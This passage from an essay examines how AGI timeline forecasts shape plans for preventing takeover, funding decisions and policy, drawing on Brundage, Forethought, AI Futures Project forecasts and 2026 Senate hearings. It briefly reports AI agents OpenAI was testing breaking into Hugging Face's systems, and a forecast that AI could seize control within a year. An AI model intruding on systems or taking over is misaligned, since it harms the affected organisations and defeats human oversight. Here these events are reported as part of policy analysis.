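Ignoring how likely each date is, someone working to prevent takeover should prioritize the 2027 scenario over the 2035 one only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more in it, by Taylor's figures. By MacAskill's, the threshold is 54%. The 2027 scenario scores lower mainly because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Authoritarian governments, particularly China's, have more influence in the 2045 scenario, which lowers its score.

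These numbers are fragile. Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, although this doesn't change the order. For 2027, Taylor puts the chance of empowering enough people with good values at 57%, while MacAskill puts it at 16%. They acknowledged that the shortest timeline could easily have come out on top if they had made the estimates on a different day, and they considered the framing of the question more important than the figures.

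Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before new organisations have grown. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. People trying to improve the future beyond preventing takeover should tentatively plan for about 2045. The Forethought note also lists strategies that depend on the date. Shares in today's leading AI companies are a better investment if AGI is near, while supporting candidates for junior political office is better if they will have time to rise. MacAskill and Taylor, like Campos, consider student outreach and work in China better suited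 to longer timelines.

### Forecasts in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts much more sharply than it had in August. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

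They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Their largest piece of evidence was the METR report, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

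Ord cites a much later date from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for full automation of remote work is 2045.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
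| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, as Ord reports | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Different milestones explain some of the gap, because AI could take over AI research before it mastered every other profession. But automating all white-collar work is close to automating all remote work, and the dates are still about 17 years apart. Recent experience somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. However, forecasters who did well over 18 months may not do well over 20 years.

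Plans can also depend on different dates. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (February 2026), Cotra suggested that many people who are relatively unworried about catastrophe expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone lobbying for a law has until that point, which could come very soon or long after the first superhuman AI researcher.

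Brundage had exempted extreme differences, such as one year versus a hundred. Some forecasts now include the short extreme. Häggström reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could plausibly seize control within 6 to 12 months, though Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain. The long extreme is less prominent, since even Erdil's median is less than 20 years away, although Ord's 80% interval reaches a century. So people can now accept Brundage's rule for moderate differences and still find that their own disagreement falls under his exception.

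Plans can change a lot at that end of the range. Jurkovic thinks that most people in AI safety without technical roles are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and should switch to seeking a pause or a drastic slowdown in that time. The AI Futures Project forecasts a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, so Ord's five-year book would lose at least that share of its value. Elmore, however, was already campaigning for a pause before these forecasts, and in her view they make a pause more urgent but don't change her goal.

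A successful pause would also change the forecast. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown but call for one, so anyone who follows their advice is trying to make the predicted date wrong. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than AGI arriving in 2027 would leave, or if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

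## Whether forecasts persuade people to act, and why Brundage changed his mind

A forecast can also matter by persuading people who do not yet take AGI seriously. Brundage thought the first big investment in timeline research had made sense partly because it could build up enough credible evidence for people to talk about AGI without sounding crazy.

By 2022 he considered that job mostly done. The recent surveys had filled a gap, since the earlier ones were decades old and had serious methodological flaws. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took AGI seriously, and other prominent researchers had said similar things in talks and interviews. Some government reports had mentioned AGI without dismissing it. Experts had also underestimated progress so often that it was easy to argue for preparing for another surprise.

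Brundage did not expect more research on timelines to persuade the people who remained unconvinced, and he didn't think that mattered much, because governments often act without a consensus and may not act even when there is one. In 2022, people were doing many things to reduce the risks of AI even though they disagreed about how to describe the systems that already existed.

Brundage also thought that anyone trying to alarm a graduate student or a policymaker could just show them what AI could already do. Asking them to imagine a system several times better or cheaper might help, but discussing AGI was usually unnecessary.

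His weakest reason concerned reputation. Around 2017, many effective altruists avoided talking publicly about short timelines because they feared speeding up progress or competition. That reluctance had faded by 2022, and Brundage worried instead that outsiders might think the movement preferred speculating about dates to making existing systems safer, especially if the people speculating had no particular skill at forecasting.

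Two commenters disagreed with him about reputation. One thought more discussion of timelines would improve it. This commenter knew people outside the movement who had been unconcerned about AI risk. Holden Karnofsky's posts on forecasting and Cotra's model had persuaded them more than descriptions of the alignment problem had. This is good evidence that timeline work can persuade newcomers, though it comes only from one person's acquaintances. But these people were responding to existing work, so their reactions don't show that a more accurate model would have persuaded anyone else.

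The other commenter thought that reputational risks this small should not influence behaviour at all, because people who worried about them would hide their honest views far too readily, which would damage trust and intellectual progress. This is a stronger objection to staying quiet about timelines than to Brundage's proposal, which was to use reputation as a tie-breaker when choosing what to work on.

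### The change of mind in 2024

When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he recalled in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had told effective altruists that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time. He had since changed his mind because he now believed that "most policymakers won't act unless they perceive the situation as urgent". If the situation is urgent, or could become so, somebody has to give a credible explanation of why.

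In the same passage he repeated that many of the right policies are "fairly independent of the exact timeline", so he had changed his mind about persuasion but not about which actions are good. These views are compatible, since a law requiring safety tests can be a good idea no matter when AGI arrives and still not pass until legislators feel some urgency. The change mainly undermines his second reason, in which he treated the people still unpersuaded as a minor problem. It also exposes a weakness in the first, because although surveys had made AGI "this century" a respectable view, a minister who expects to leave office in four years can accept it and do nothing.

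Brundage called for measurements of what AI systems can do, extrapolations from those measurements, and analysis of what particular policies would achieve, not for more surveys of AGI dates. He thought public information already justified a sense of urgency, but nobody had yet presented it well enough. He also hoped to be more credible once he was independent, because people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from the industry.

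One of his plans did depend on a date. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of causing catastrophes within the next few years at most. That left little time to set up new institutions, so he was particularly interested in using existing legal powers and shaping how the EU implemented its AI Act. This plan is an example of what he had asked for in 2022, a realistic case of timelines changing policy conclusions.

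Brundage cautioned that policy might still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous. He had a strong sense that people inside the industry found it easier to feel how fast AI was advancing, although the public could use almost the same systems, and he wasn't sure why. This counts against his 2022 view that showing people current capabilities would be enough to persuade them to act. It also counts against relying on better forecasts, because it suggests that officials are missing something other than information.

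His main historical example was a single line about COVID and the many earlier warnings about pandemic preparedness. It supports his claim that governments neglect problems that don't feel urgent, but it doesn't show that better warnings would have helped. Experts had warned repeatedly, and governments took drastic action only once the disease was spreading. Someone who believes in forecasts could reply that those warnings gave no date, but nobody could have given a reliable one, so the case can't show whether a dated warning would have worked. Brundage listed COVID, climate change and the rise of Hitler as cases to study to learn why some problems come to seem urgent and others don't.

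In December 2024, Brundage (2024) wrote that "we're much more likely to run out of time to prepare" than to run out of energy for AI. In May and June 2025, he wrote about judging the safety practices of whole companies rather than individual AI systems, and about the limits of an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Those subjects are close to the actions he had recommended in 2022 regardless of when AGI arrives.

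### Whether officials need more urgency

In the replies to Holly Elmore's 2025 post on robust plans, people disagreed about whether timeline models convince officials or mostly cause panic and quibbling. Seifert's *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* argues in more detail against pressuring officials. They constantly meet well-credentialed people, representing dozens of causes, who predict a global catastrophe unless governments act within two to four years. Officials can't investigate every claim, so they rely on a few close confidants and a somewhat larger team. Teams that last tend to assume outsiders are missing something, and most change course only after a harsh shock.

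Seifert recommends helping officials with their immediate problems, even ones only vaguely related to AI, to earn enough trust for a longer conversation. In Seifert's view, many key people are already worried but don't clearly understand the threats or the solutions. Detailed scenarios can help with that, while a deadline from a stranger usually achieves nothing and may end the relationship. Seifert offers experience and a plausible account of how organisations behave, but no data. The advice also takes time to follow, which is a serious drawback if the deadline is real.

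In summer 2026 the head of the think tank CeSIA argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Of the 1,534 written submissions the United Nations had received for a dialogue on AI governance, 518 contained "cyber", 15 contained "artificial general intelligence" and one contained "takeover". Forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, but the writer counted only about three who would push for safety even against their own interests. The writer discloses that CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

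These figures suggest that Brundage's first reason was too optimistic. By 2022 the evidence had led people who read it to take AGI seriously, but four years later most organisations taking part in an AI consultation did not mention AGI. The CeSIA post adds that dates matter to politicians because they have little reason to prioritise a problem they expect to arrive after they leave office.

But the post's writer thinks additional effort does more good in advocacy than in timeline research, and that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. The post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods known, shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Ministers may differ from voters, but the result makes it hard to believe that one meeting would change a minister's mind. Brundage had doubted that more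 of the same evidence would persuade people who weren't already convinced. The CeSIA view is that many of them had never heard the evidence, and that repetition can work where a better argument does not.

### The 2026 dispute over funding forecasts

In spring 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction-market site, went much further than Brundage in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The piece estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The writer could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, but saw very few cases in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. The writer thought forecasting had survived in the movement's culture because it is fun and feels productive.

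Most of that money went to platforms, tournaments and research on forecasting methods, so the complaint is only partly about AGI timelines. Still, it resembles Brundage's 2022 request for historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence was confidential, including work with AI companies on when it is safe to build more capable systems, and advice to senior US national-security officials. In one public example, forecasters in a tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) told the institute that this had played a role in its decision to fund better benchmarks. This is a documented case of a forecast helping to change a plan, though the funder was already interested in forecasting. The chief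 executive also admitted being underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI progress.

Someone from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, agreed that funders had put too much into platforms and research. This person thought the useful part was helping particular decision-makers, and the centre was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of its policy. A researcher at Founders Pledge, which has made forecasting grants, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. The researcher thought institutions gain more from the process of forecasting, which forces people to ask precise questions and bring their disagreements into the open. If so, a minister's staff may learn more from making a rough forecast than from reading an excellent one.

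Coefficient Giving had by then closed its Forecasting Fund, which had granted $15.9 million in 2025. The critic welcomed the closure but expected the funder to keep granting at least $5 million a year for forecasting through other channels.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the critic also predicted that *AI 2027* would prove far too aggressive and make AI safety advocates look like the boy who cried wolf. One of the scenario's forecasters was "quite worried" about this, but had found that many readers asked whether events were moving in the scenario's direction and did not treat its dates as a confident prediction.

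News coverage was sometimes less careful. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings of their revised dates. By November, though, at least one important measure was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Jurkovic cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for about March 2027. Any damage to credibility from premature dates therefore depends heavily on when people check the forecasts.

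### Attention and action in Washington

Political attention to AI has often produced little regulation. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) reviewed almost two years of policy organisations' work after ChatGPT's release and concluded that the opportunity had been too small for their ambitions.

Officials can also believe that AGI is near without knowing what to do about it. Ben Buchanan, a senior AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade and was urging others to take this seriously. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* raised the question of what taking it seriously would mean. *AI 2027* then drew around a million visitors in its first few weeks. Later in 2025, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz saw signs of growing awareness at a House hearing on AI, although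 members spent most of it talking about beating authoritarian rivals.

The closest thing to a test of whether forecasts persuade people to act came in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that this and related warnings "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a safety bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a stricter one. He also arranged a private briefing for senators, and The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed Ajeya Cotra among the speakers. A week after the briefing, Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal AI department (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill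 to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

A warning that gave a date had clearly got attention, but it came from an insider who had given up a job to deliver it, not from a survey or a model. The bipartisan bill was already in progress, and Cruz said it was about biological and nuclear threats. There had also been a serious incident in July, when AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

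On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He called for much more transparency from the companies and asked the government to make them move computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

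Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, used the kind of evidence Brundage had called for in 2024. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn reported that Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

However, Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the senators' main example was the Hugging Face break-in. Josh Hawley, the chairman, suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, a proposal that does not depend on a forecast. When witnesses described AI systems building their own successors, the discussion turned to whether safeguards would let China get ahead. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a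 government which censors the internet would let AI agents run out of control. So a forecast of powerful AI can make officials feel urgency about winning a race as well as about safety. Brundage's 2024 argument depends on urgency about safety, and he had criticised proposals to race as especially bad.

The executive branch took some practical steps, mostly to find out about problems. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models, an arrangement that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compared to the one under President Biden. In October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and ordered work on incident reporting, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States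 would propose an incident warning system with China, but the title of Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026) indicates that he was unimpressed by alarm on its own.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that METR's November report led some people in AI safety to give up on legislation because they thought it could not pass in time. Brundage had not discussed this effect. Hashim called giving up premature, although he thought the prospects for a federal law within months were grim. Jurkovic would wait to lobby the federal government until there was a major incident, roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, which implies that an incident would do more than a forecast to make Congress act.

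California may move faster. A report commissioned by its governor recommended giving the state the power to limit AI systems' work on improving AI and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. Even if they become law, it will be hard to say how much the forecasts contributed, because the Hugging Face break-in, the resignation at Anthropic and the METR report all came within about five months.
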